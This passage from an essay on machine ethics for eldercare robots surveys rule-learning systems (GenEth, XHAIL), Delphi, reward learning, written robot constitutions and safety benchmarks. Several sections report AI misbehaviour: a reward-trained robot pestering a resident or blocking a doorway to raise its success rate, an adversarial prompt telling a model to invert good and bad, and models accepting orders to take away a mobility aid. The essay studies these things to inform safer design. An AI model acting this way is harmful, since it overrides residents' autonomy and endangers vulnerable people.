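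*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) ← (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,ₘ)

Here *p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) means that action *a*₁ is ethically preferable to action *a*₂. Each Δ*d* is the differential for one duty, each *v* is a lower bound, and ∨ means "or". Action *a*₁ is preferable if its differentials reach every bound in at least one set of brackets.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the search for these bounds with a car that can take control from its driver. The same steps, with the same differentials, apply to a robot deciding whether to tell a nurse about a refused tablet. Suppose only two duties matter, preventing harm (*h*) and respecting autonomy (*a*), and each score runs from −1 to +1, so the differentials run from −2 to +2.

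1. The first tablet is a vitamin, and the ethicist judges that the robot should not tell the nurse. Staying silent scores (0, +1) and telling her scores (0, −1), so the differentials are (0, +2). The program also records the wrongly ordered pair, (0, −2).
2. The program starts with the lowest possible bounds, (−2, −2), which cover every pair. It raises them until they exclude the wrongly ordered one. A bound of −1 on autonomy is enough, so the first rule is Δ*a* ≥ −1.
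3. The second tablet is a heart drug, and the ethicist judges that the robot should tell the nurse. Telling her scores (+1, −1) and staying silent scores (−1, +1). The differentials are (+2, −2), and those of the wrongly ordered pair are (−2, +2).
4. The first rule now gives the wrong answer for the heart drug, so the program goes back to the lowest bounds. Raising both to −1 excludes both wrongly ordered pairs, but it also excludes the correct verdict on the heart drug.
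5. To recover that verdict, the program adds a second set of bounds and raises the one for preventing harm to 1. This set covers the heart drug and neither of the wrongly ordered pairs.

The final rule is (Δ*h* ≥ −1 ∧ Δ*a* ≥ −1) ∨ Δ*h* ≥ 1. One action is preferable to another if it does better at preventing harm or is at most one point worse on each duty.

The program raises the bounds only as far as the examples require, so the rule also covers pairs that nobody has judged. This is useful but can leave some choices unresolved. For example, with a mild painkiller, telling the nurse might be one point better at preventing harm and one point worse for autonomy. The differentials (+1, −1) satisfy the second half of the rule, and those of the reversed pair, (−1, +1), satisfy the first half, so the rule makes each action preferable to the other. The two actions stay tied until the ethicist judges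 a similar case.

GenEth also checks the ethicist's descriptions. If she enters two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. Unless one of the verdicts was a mistake, the cases must differ in a way the scores leave out, so she has to add a duty or widen a scale. In the driving example, the third case led to new duties to keep within the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people. The fourth required wider scales for collisions and for harm. Anderson and Anderson think the same process can help when ethicists disagree with one another, because it shows whether they disagree about which features matter, how far each is present or how much each should count.

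An ethicist used GenEth to develop a rule for the tablet problem itself, which Anderson and Anderson set out in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. It compares notifying an overseer with not notifying one, using duties to minimise harm, maximise benefit and respect autonomy. One action is preferable to the other if any of these conditions holds:

- Its differential for minimising harm is at least 1.
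- Its differential for benefit is at least 3.
- Its differentials are at least −1 for minimising harm, −3 for benefit and −1 for autonomy.

The robot notifies the overseer when a missed dose would do harm or lose a large benefit, and otherwise does not report the refusal. This is close to MedEthEx's rule, but it lacks the condition that protected the religious patient. The first condition does not depend on autonomy, so the robot responds the same way to a resident who refuses a heart drug out of lifelong conviction as to one who is confused. That may be acceptable, since telling a nurse is milder than pressing the resident to change her mind. Because the rule is short, a reader can notice the missing condition and ask about it.

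### From duty scores to a robot's next action

The Andersons put a rule of this kind on a NAO humanoid, and believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes the eldercare version. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low, whether it is time for a medication reminder and whether the patient has refused medicine. A decision tree, a branching series of questions, turns these perceptions into a score for every action on every duty. The robot then ranks its actions using the learned principle and performs the top one.

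It has six actions. It can charge its battery, remind the patient to take a medicine and fetch it, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn a patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go and look for a task. For a refused tablet, the intended sequence is a reminder, then a warning, then a call to the overseer if the warning gets no positive response. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give the scores for one situation:

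| Duty | Remind | Charge | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

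To compare reminding with charging, the robot subtracts the scores for charging from the scores for reminding. Reminding scores two points higher for honouring commitments (1 − (−1) = 2) and two points lower for maintaining readiness (−1 − 1 = −2). Both actions score −1 for doing good, so that difference is 0, as are all the others. The full list of differentials is (2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The principle ranks reminding above charging and the other four actions.

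With this method, the robot can act on ethical considerations to help someone, as well as to avoid doing wrong. Anderson and Anderson describe an imagined day in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking puts off his medicine, and the robot accepts the delay and continues its rounds. Later, when he will soon be in pain without it, the robot reminds him again. He ignores the reminder, so the robot explains the problem to him. When he still doesn't respond, it tells a nurse. At each step, the robot sorts its actions again using the current scores.

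The scores therefore matter as much as the principle. In the table, reminding someone to take her medicine scores −1 for doing good, while going to look for a task scores +1, which a nurse might reasonably find odd. The decision tree that produces the scores comes from examples supplied by the project's ethicist, so a consensus about which action is preferable does not show that other ethicists would have chosen the same scores. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, report versions of the design in simulation and on a real robot.

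### Whether other ethicists agree

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving, then compared the answers with the program's. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 of the questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

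One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it 95 out of 112 times, or about 85%, and the one who agreed least often did so on 75% of the questions. Both figures are still well above the 50% expected from guessing between two actions.

About 60% of the questions were also training cases. GenEth accepts a rule only if it fits every training case, so the program had to give the project's verdicts on those questions. An outside ethicist's agreement with those verdicts is useful evidence of consensus, but it doesn't show that the program can extend the project's judgement to new cases. Only about 11 questions tested that ability. Two of them were about driving, one with a driver slightly over the speed limit and the other with a driver braking for a bale of hay. The hay question was the same as a training case except that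 no car was following close behind.

The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again after a patient refuses treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to leave such a sensitive question to a machine, and that agreement was clearer on medication reminders. In a care home, however, the two issues overlap, because a robot that reminds a resident about a tablet she has already refused is asking her to reconsider her treatment.

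Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, provide evidence from outside the Andersons' project. They asked when it is acceptable to deceive someone struggling with a task. In one scenario, a frustrated older adult is learning to sort pills, and deception might keep them engaged. In the other, an adult or a robot could let a frustrated child win at the board game Connect Four by playing badly or letting the child cheat. A hundred lay people gave their own opinions. Twenty-two ethics experts instead applied five formal theories to each scenario and could answer "uncertain".

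Chen and colleagues found the clearest differences when the older adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row. In these cases, lay people were significantly less likely to accept deception about the pills than about the game. Experts were too when they applied utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics or the ethics of care, but not when they applied social justice theory. When the older adult and the child had each made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care.

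The survey gives the Andersons some support, because rival theories led to similar patterns of answers about a concrete case. But Chen and colleagues left out the "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of expert responses on pill sorting and 38% on the game. Some experts may have answered "uncertain" because they did not know a theory well. The statistical tests compared the two scenarios and did not measure how far the experts agreed about either. The experts also reported what a theory implied, whereas GenEth requires their own considered verdicts. The survey therefore cannot refute the claim of consensus, but it gives reason to doubt that consensus is easy to find, even on a routine task like sorting pills. On the Andersons' own view, a robot would have to leave the unsettled cases to a person.

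### Learning from very few examples

If only cases with agreed verdicts can serve as training data, there will be few of them. Anderson and Anderson chose inductive logic programming (ILP) partly for this reason, and compared it with fixed weights for each duty and with support vector machines. Fixed weights cannot handle duties that interact in complicated ways, but ILP can. A support vector machine, a statistical method that finds a boundary between two classes of examples, can also handle them, but it gives almost no explanation of its verdicts. Engineers can try to extract rules from it afterwards, but those rules may overlap or leave gaps, and some extraction methods require them to set aside training cases when few are available.

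Anderson and Anderson found that a decision tree built from their six driving cases covered fewer new cases than GenEth's rule and was less clear, although decision trees are generally easier to read. Six cases are too few to show much about how the two methods compare in general. The later eldercare robot does use a decision tree, but for the separate task of producing duty scores.

ILP can also revise a rule as examples arrive. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, trained a customer-service chatbot in this way. Their first example was an unethical answer that advertised a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight. From this, the program formed the rule that every answer is unethical, which would have prevented a care robot from answering at all. The second example was an acceptable answer backed by evidence, and the program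 narrowed the rule to answers that lack supporting evidence. Later examples added a condition about spreading false beliefs. The program corrected the rule quickly, but with so few examples, their order can matter a great deal.

### Learning when not to take insulin

Dyoub and colleagues later applied the approach to a care home. They combine ILP with answer set programming (ASP), so the learned rules can use negation as failure. In their story, a robot called Hal works in a home where many residents have diabetes. One resident, Carla, asks Hal to take insulin from another resident, Dave, and bring it to her. Hal has not met this situation before, so it asks a human teacher, Robin. Robin asks whether Dave is diabetic, because if he is, taking his insulin would harm him.

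The learning program, XHAIL, receives six judged examples about four residents:

| Resident | Time | Recorded as not diabetic? | Verdict on taking the insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Unethical |
| 1 | 5 | Yes | Not unethical |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Not unethical |
| 2 | 7 | No | Unethical |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | Not unethical |
| 5 | 4 | No | Unethical |

XHAIL derives the rule in three steps. First, it collects the verdicts it has to explain, which are the three "unethical" ones. Next, it lists everything that its permitted vocabulary can express about each of those examples, and replaces the particular resident and time with the variables *V*1 and *V*2. All three examples then look the same: *V*1 is a person, *V*2 is a time, and the program cannot show that *V*1 is not diabetic at *V*2. Finally, it searches for a rule made from these parts that fits all six verdicts. With the spelling tidied,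 the result is:

unethical(takeInsulinFrom, *V*1, *V*2) ← person(*V*1), time(*V*2), not notdiabetic(*V*1, *V*2)

The double negative is deliberate. The first "not" is negation as failure, so the rule means that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless the record shows that the person is not diabetic.

This is a sensible rule, but the program had little left to learn. Before learning began, people declared which conditions the rule could contain. Apart from the requirements that *V*1 be a person and *V*2 a time, they allowed only "notdiabetic" and its negation. That left three plausible rules: taking insulin was always unethical, unethical only when the record showed that the person was not diabetic, or unethical only when the record did not show this. One example of each verdict would have been enough to choose among them.

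The vocabulary also ruled out other answers that a person might want to consider. XHAIL could not learn that Dave's consent matters or that Carla's need might be urgent, because it had no terms for consent or urgency. The rule could not even mention that Dave had insulin, although every example included that fact. Robin had already identified diabetes as the morally relevant feature in the question, and the program worked out which way it counted.

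The examples play a larger part in the second derivation, which is set during the COVID-19 pandemic. Dave asks Hal to help him leave his room for a coffee at the bar, and Robin asks whether Dave has tested positive. The vocabulary now contains two conditions, going out and testing positive, and their negations. Each condition can be required, forbidden or left out, which gives nine possible combinations. The teacher judges it unethical for a resident to go out after testing positive, but accepts the cases of residents who go out without a positive test and of one who tests positive but stays in. Only one of the nine combinations fits all these verdicts. It requires both conditions, so going out is unethical when the person has tested positive.

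Ten possible conditions would give 59,049 combinations, so the examples would have to rule out far more of them. Having more conditions would let the program find a distinction its teachers had overlooked, but would also make an accidental pattern more likely to fit a handful of cases. Dyoub and colleagues say the scarcity of training examples is a big challenge for ethics in general, and plan to collect many more scenarios for training and evaluation.

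### Larger collections of judged cases

Courts have produced many more written judgments to learn from, and recent work derives readable rules from them. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) defines a task in which a program receives five to ten related precedents, each containing the facts, the litigation process, the legal analysis and the judgment. The program must produce a short set of rules, each with a condition, a pattern of behaviour and a legal consequence. A rule counts only if it applies to more than half of the precedents, which prevents the program from turning an isolated exception into a general norm.

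That requirement would be risky for a care robot. Each of MedEthEx's four conditions covers exactly one of its four training cases, so a majority test would have rejected all four conditions. The condition that protects fully autonomous refusals came from a single religious patient. Such patients might always be a small minority in a collection of ordinary refusals, and a rule that suited most residents could still wrong them. GenEth instead has to fit every case, so it preserves rare exceptions but cannot discount a mistaken verdict.

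Language models may reduce the labour of preparing cases. *RLJP* (2025) gives a model groups of precedents that involve violations of the same legal provisions and led to the same accusation. The model summarises the factors that the cases share and writes them as a rule in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A care home could try something similar with nurses' notes on refused medicine, without asking an ethicist to score every action by hand. In *RLJP*, however, the legal provisions constrain what the model may write. With nurses' notes, the only constraints would be the general principles of medical ethics, which Dyoub and colleagues consider too abstract to settle particular cases.

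## The case for statistical models

In 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. Each case described one person killing another or allowing another to die, along with a motive or a consequence, such as self-defence or relief from extreme suffering. The network processed the description one piece at a time, keeping a numerical summary of the earlier pieces, and then classified the act. After each training case, a program compared the output with Guarini's verdict and adjusted the network's weights to reduce the error. The trained network could classify cases outside its training set, although nobody had given it a rule about killing.

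The network had learned a kind of moral similarity. It represented each case as a list of numbers, which worked like a position on a map, and placed cases close together when they resembled one another in relevant ways. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) argues that implicit reasons, much like Ross's prima facie duties, structure this map. He points out that the network cannot represent these reasons to itself or offer them to anyone else, although a separate process might use its map to argue from one case to a similar one.

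Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, holds that good moral judgement does not depend on principles, and suggested that neural networks might show how people manage without them. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses networks like Guarini's to question that suggestion. Short standards about what counts for or against an act still seem useful for describing how two cases resemble each other. The networks therefore support the more modest claim that a system can apply moral standards nobody has written down, which is all a robot's designer needs.

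Paul Churchland's essay *Rules* likens moral knowledge to the skill of an athlete, a pianist or a chess master, and argues that no living creature could pick out the relevant rules from a vast store and apply them in time to act. The point about speed is weak for robots, since De Sanctis and colleagues' software applies its rules almost instantly, but the point about skill is stronger. An experienced nurse can often tell a real refusal from a morning grumble, but would struggle to write down how. The learned rules in the previous section could not capture this skill either, because somebody had to choose their vocabulary first, and Hal's, for example, had no word for consent. A model trained on ordinary language already has the word and thousands of examples of how people use it.

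### From a description to a verdict

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, applied the idea on a far larger scale. Their model, Delphi, takes a situation in plain English and outputs a moral judgement. They trained it on examples because hand-coded logic had proved brittle in earlier artificial intelligence, and because principles often conflict with no agreed way to resolve them, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. They also wanted to limit the influence of their own values, since researchers who write principles have to decide which ones to consider.

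The method resembles the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to present many people with particular cases, collect their judgements and look for the patterns behind them. Jiang and colleagues assembled 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets and called the collection the Commonsense Norm Bank. Most of it comes from Social Chemistry, a set of judgements about everyday situations. The rest covers short stories, simple moral scenarios and social prejudice.

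Delphi turns a sentence into a verdict roughly as follows:

1. The program splits the sentence into words and parts of words, and converts each into a list of numbers.
2. Successive layers of the network adjust each list in light of the others. "Killing a bear" therefore produces different numbers when "to save a child" follows it than when "to please a child" does.
3. From these numbers, the model calculates how probable each possible answer is. It outputs a class (positive, discretionary or negative) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".
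4. During training, the program compares the output with the answer in the Norm Bank. It then changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the recorded answer becomes more probable next time.

The model has about 11 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues built it on UNICORN, an existing language model for answering common-sense questions. Common-sense knowledge matters for moral judgement. For example, a system needs information about what electricity does to identify what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

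The bear examples show why statistical models are attractive. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Nobody had to list saving and pleasing as exceptions. Similarly, a carer could describe a resident who has waved away her vitamin twice and is now crying, without first scoring each action on seven duties.

Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations in which added context could change the verdict. When the context changed people's judgement, Delphi's output always changed in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases by the same amount.

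On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi's judgements matched those of crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. Without examples in their prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 79.5% and GPT-3 scored 60.2%, but GPT-3 reached 82.8% when given worked examples. A few examples can hardly have improved GPT-3's moral judgement, so part of Delphi's lead probably comes from training on the Norm Bank's conventions. Delphi still reached 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of its training data, or about 1,700 judgements. A large care provider could perhaps collect that many judged refusals, though GenEth needed only a handful.

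These scores measure agreement with the crowd. If the same rate held in a care home, a robot making 50 such judgements a day would disagree with the crowd on three or four of them, and the score does not measure how serious those disagreements would be. Other tests share this limitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. They doubt that this adequately tests the reasoning that real use requires.

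### Whose judgements the model learns

Jiang and colleagues report that the people behind the Norm Bank were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, and that Delphi represents the morals of a limited part of the population. Its knowledge of other cultures is patchy. Delphi correctly classes a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it also classes eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive. A robot that made this mistake while helping people eat could regularly offend them.

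To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities. This gave 8,094 sentences, such as the statement that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of them, and in about 6% of those about wealth or class. When the sentences were worded as rights that people *should* have, the failure rate fell to 0.2%. So Delphi failed partly because it treated statements of principle as descriptions of the world, in which poor people often go without their rights.

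Developers usually fix a statistical model by training it on more data. Jiang and colleagues took 78,131 queries that members of the public had typed into Delphi's online demonstration, many about race or gender, and had crowdworkers correct the answers. Retraining on the corrections cut the failure rate from 1.3% to 0.7%. This is a real improvement, but a less certain fix than editing a SLEEC rule, because nobody can identify the parameters that encoded the prejudice or be sure that it is gone.

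A model for care could learn from people closer to the work. Meier, Hein and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, used machine learning to train an advisory system on clinical ethics cases. The system weighs beneficence, non-maleficence and patient autonomy in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named concepts joined by links of varying strength. This training suits a care model better than Delphi's, but people must again decide which features of a case to enter. Meier and colleagues also say it is difficult to turn the three principles into usable quantities.

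The choice of judges matters most where groups disagree. Nurses may think a third reminder about a heart tablet is plainly right, while residents find it insulting. A model trained on both sets of labels will tend to follow whichever group supplied more of them, and in a dataset of a million labels, averaging can hide the disagreement. The Andersons' method would leave the reminder case out of the training data, and a SLEEC consultation would at least reveal the disagreement.

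### Delphi's critics

Delphi went online in October 2021. Social media users began posting examples of its answers almost immediately, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). Some critics objected to the whole project as well as to particular answers. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a system that predicts a moral judgement for any situation also prescribes one, and that no model should be treated as having the authority to do so. It also warns researchers against assuming that future technology must depend on automated moral judgements made without the involvement of the people affected.

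Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes what its participants think, and that releasing those judgements does not mean endorsing them. They also say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. Some critics think moral disagreement makes the project hopeless, but Jiang and colleagues answer that research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between people's moral systems. They add that companies already use AI for decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, so leaving machines without any moral training has drawbacks too.

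The last reply is good, and it applies to care robots because they will keep reminding people to take their tablets whatever philosophers conclude. The first reply works for a website but not for a robot. On a website, "it's okay" can report what some Americans think. If a robot gives the third reminder because the model's output was "it's okay", the prediction has become a decision about a particular woman who was not in the survey. Somebody has to justify that use of the prediction, and the accuracy figure does not justify it.

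### Learning from rewards

A robot can also learn from the results of its own actions. In reinforcement learning, designers encode ethical judgements in the numerical rewards and penalties they attach to outcomes, and training changes the robot's behaviour to increase the total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot gains 10 points when the resident takes a dose, loses 2 for each reminder, and has a 30% chance of success with each reminder. Another reminder then gains an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 1 point. Leaving the resident alone scores 0, so the robot reminds her again.

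The robot does not know the 30% figure in advance, but it can estimate the value of a reminder, *Q*, from experience. After each reminder it observes the points gained or lost, *r*, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards them:

*Q* ← *Q* + 0.1 × (*r* − *Q*)

If *Q* starts at 0 and the first reminder works, *r* is 10 − 2 = 8 and *Q* rises to 0.8. If the next one fails, *r* is −2 and *Q* falls to 0.52. After many reminders the estimate settles around 1.

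This calculation doesn't change when the resident says no. The next reminder still has a 30% chance of working and is still worth 1 point, so the robot keeps reminding her until she gives in. On average that takes between three and four reminders, but about one dose in 35 would take more than ten.

The obvious remedy is to include autonomy in the reward, but the designer has to choose how. With a fixed penalty of 1.5 for each reminder, a reminder is worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 points, so the robot never gives one, even to a resident who was half asleep the first time. A penalty that grows with each reminder works better. If it is 0.4 for the first, 0.8 for the second and 1.2 for the third, the reminders are worth 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2 points, so the robot gives two and stops.

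If the tablet is a heart drug and the designer values the dose at 50 points, a reminder brings 15 points on average, and the same growing penalty allows 32 reminders. To prevent so many reminders, the designer has to give the robot another option, such as calling the nurse, and assign points to that too. Each number is an ethical judgement, but a family would not easily recognise 0.4 as their mother's right to be left alone.

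Unlike the other approaches, reward-based learning lets the robot discover what works. It might find that reminders after breakfast succeed twice as often as reminders before it, and so pester the resident less. But it will also discover any other tactic that raises the success rate. If blocking the doorway gets more tablets taken and the reward doesn't penalise it, training will favour blocking the doorway.

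Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that such designs have a deeper fault, because a single trained policy decides both what would achieve the robot's purpose and what is morally permissible, and afterwards nobody can separate the two. Suppose a resident's daughter asks why the robot reminded her mother five times. Nobody can point to a step where the policy put her mother's health above her mother's autonomy, so the daughter has nothing specific to contest. Jahn and colleagues propose a separate logical module to decide what is permissible. A defender of the single policy can reply that the weights given to each concern are at least recorded and can be changed. That is true of the illustration, with its four or five numbers, but much less true of a large model whose training combined many rewards.

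### Robots with written constitutions

Newer robots can use general-purpose models trained on text, images and video. A vision-language model uses camera images and instructions to determine what should happen, and other software turns its output into movement. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is one such vision-language model. According to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026), it accepts text, images, video and audio and is based on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash. People can use such a model as a moral judge by asking it whether an action is acceptable.

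People can also give a statistical model rules in ordinary language. In 2009, a roboticist explained that nobody could build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) more or less did this with their own English rules in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They put a list of rules, which they call a constitution, at the start of a model's prompt and asked whether a proposed action would violate it. One of their constitutions includes the rule "I should communicate clearly and obtain consent before performing any actions". A constitution is as readable as the hand-written rules it resembles, but the moral judgement, such as what counts as consent, still lies in the model's parameters.

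Sermanet and colleagues built a benchmark called ASIMOV to test the constitutions. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A language model suggested a way to make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. Other questions came from reports of injuries treated in American hospitals and from moral dilemmas. People labelled many of the test instructions as desirable or undesirable, and a model's score is the share of these labels it matched.

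Most of the candidate constitutions came from the model-written rules. In a second procedure, a language model revised them by inventing a case in which a rule would go wrong, writing an amendment to cover it, and repeating the process. Asimov's first law, for instance, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so an amendment refers to minimising harm.

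Each constitution was also tested with an adversarial prompt that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal test | Adversarial test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
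| What a good person would do, one round of amendment | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Hippocratic oath | 1,860 | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 128 generated rules, ten rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues emphasise the 84.3% in the last row, which averages the two tests. The gain is smaller in normal use, where the model scored 83.6% with no constitution and about four points more with the longest one in the table. Amendments raised the scores of several constitutions but lowered those of Asimov's laws. The 32 generated rules scored lower in the normal test than no rules. The comparison with no constitution is also imperfect, because without one the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule.

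Most of the moral competence in the ordinary work of a care home came from the model. A thousand characters about what a good person would do worked slightly better than 300,000 characters of detailed rules. This is good evidence for the statistical approach, at least on questions that most people would answer alike. The detailed rules helped when something had corrupted the model's judgement. But one of the main reasons for writing rules down is that people can read them, and few families will read rules as long as a short novel.

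A live demonstration showed that a model can apply a sensible rule loosely. Connected to a video call, the model correctly allowed cutting a banana with a knife and forbade cutting a hand. Another time, it forbade cutting the banana because it classed the banana as fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues decline to call this objection a mistake because some people would agree with it.

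### Recognising danger

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) use a second version of the benchmark to test whether models understand physical harm. In one case, taken from a real injury report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury and its severity, then say whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother at once, would remove, reduce, increase or not affect the risk. Five people rated each case, and the researchers discarded those on which the raters disagreed too much.

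On the 319 written cases, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did this without being given a list of household dangers, and few designers of hand-written rules would have thought of the grandmother's pill case. Judging actions was harder. The best models were right about an action's effect in 74% of cases, and about the severity of the remaining risk in 66%. Judging actions matters more for a care robot, because the robot has to do something about the pill. Scores also fell when the models had to watch a video of the danger.

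Jindal and colleagues then gave the models limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. Every model broke its limits in more than 30% of cases. One of Google's robot models had the lowest rate of violations after training on 200 labelled examples, which suggests that a little data can reduce a specific weakness. Smaller versions of the models generally did worse, and a robot that has to react within a second may need a small one.

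Google has since released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) calls its safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and noticing people nearby. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains on both. A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the software that moves the robot, and whether it asks for a person's help when it is uncertain. Asking for help would be valuable when a resident refuses a tablet, since a robot that cannot tell whether she understands her refusal ought to fetch someone who can. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add 1,632 tasks in *EmbodiSafety*, some about a single moment and others about a longer course of action, because they think earlier tests relied too much on rule-following and yes-or-no answers.

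These benchmarks all deal mainly with accidents, such as a child putting a pill in their mouth. Almost everyone agrees that the child should spit it out, so answers can be scored as right or wrong. A model could pass every one of these tests and still give a competent adult unwanted reminders about her vitamins.

### Who gets help first

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested choices on which people disagree. They told four language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) to act as a robot that could help only one party first. Three of the nine scenarios concern care. In these, the robot has to choose between three residents and one in a dementia therapy session, between a distressed child and a distressed grandparent, and between a chief executive and a homeless patient who both need rehabilitation.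 Each model faced every scenario in four languages (English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish) and four prompt styles, with 100 runs of each combination, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

The comparison came from the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare. People in all four of the audit's countries (the United States, China, Japan and Mexico) tended to favour larger groups, the young and those of higher status, but to different degrees. The preference for larger groups, for example, is much stronger in the United States than in Japan. Ng and Kasneci asked whether the models' choices put the countries in the same order, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

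τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means that every pair of countries is in the right order, and 0 means that right and wrong orders cancel out. Pairs that the model treats identically count toward the total number of pairs, but as neither right nor wrong. Overall, τ was 0.086. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.315, and DeepSeek R1 scored slightly below zero. In nearly half of the results on larger and smaller groups, the model's choices were identical for all four countries. By a combined measure, about 31% of the English and Spanish results followed local preferences well, compared with about 18% of the Chinese and Japanese ones. Telling the model which country it was in had little reliable effect. Only prompts with examples of local attitudes helped consistently, and asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the results worse.

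It is unclear whether a care robot *should* follow these preferences. Even if people in some country would rather save an executive than a homeless man, a good nurse there would treat both alike. Ng and Kasneci accept that their benchmark describes attitudes without prescribing any, and that moving it from fatal crashes to everyday help is risky. The forced choice also excludes calling for help, which a sensible robot would often do.

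Their findings about consistency are more worrying because they do not depend on the benchmark. In 9 of 16 sets of runs on the rehabilitation scenario, GPT-4o chose the homeless patient every time. In 14 of 16 sets on rebooking a cancelled journey, it chose the celebrity over the ordinary traveller every time. Either policy might be defensible, but no one decided that higher status should help people at a ticket desk but hurt them in a clinic. A home that bought a robot because it was fair in one task could not tell from that how it would behave in another.

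Earlier research had found that language models in charge of robots could treat people differently according to who they were. In a 2024 study by Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt and colleagues, models labelled "mute" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people. Some also accepted dangerous or unlawful instructions, including one to take away a person's mobility aid, which is among the worst things a care robot could do to someone who cannot walk without a frame.

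The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may well behave better. Ng and Kasneci found that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt, which gives some reason for hope. The same finding means that replacing a robot's model can change whom it helps first, even if the home's instructions stay the same.

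## The case for combining learned models with explicit rules

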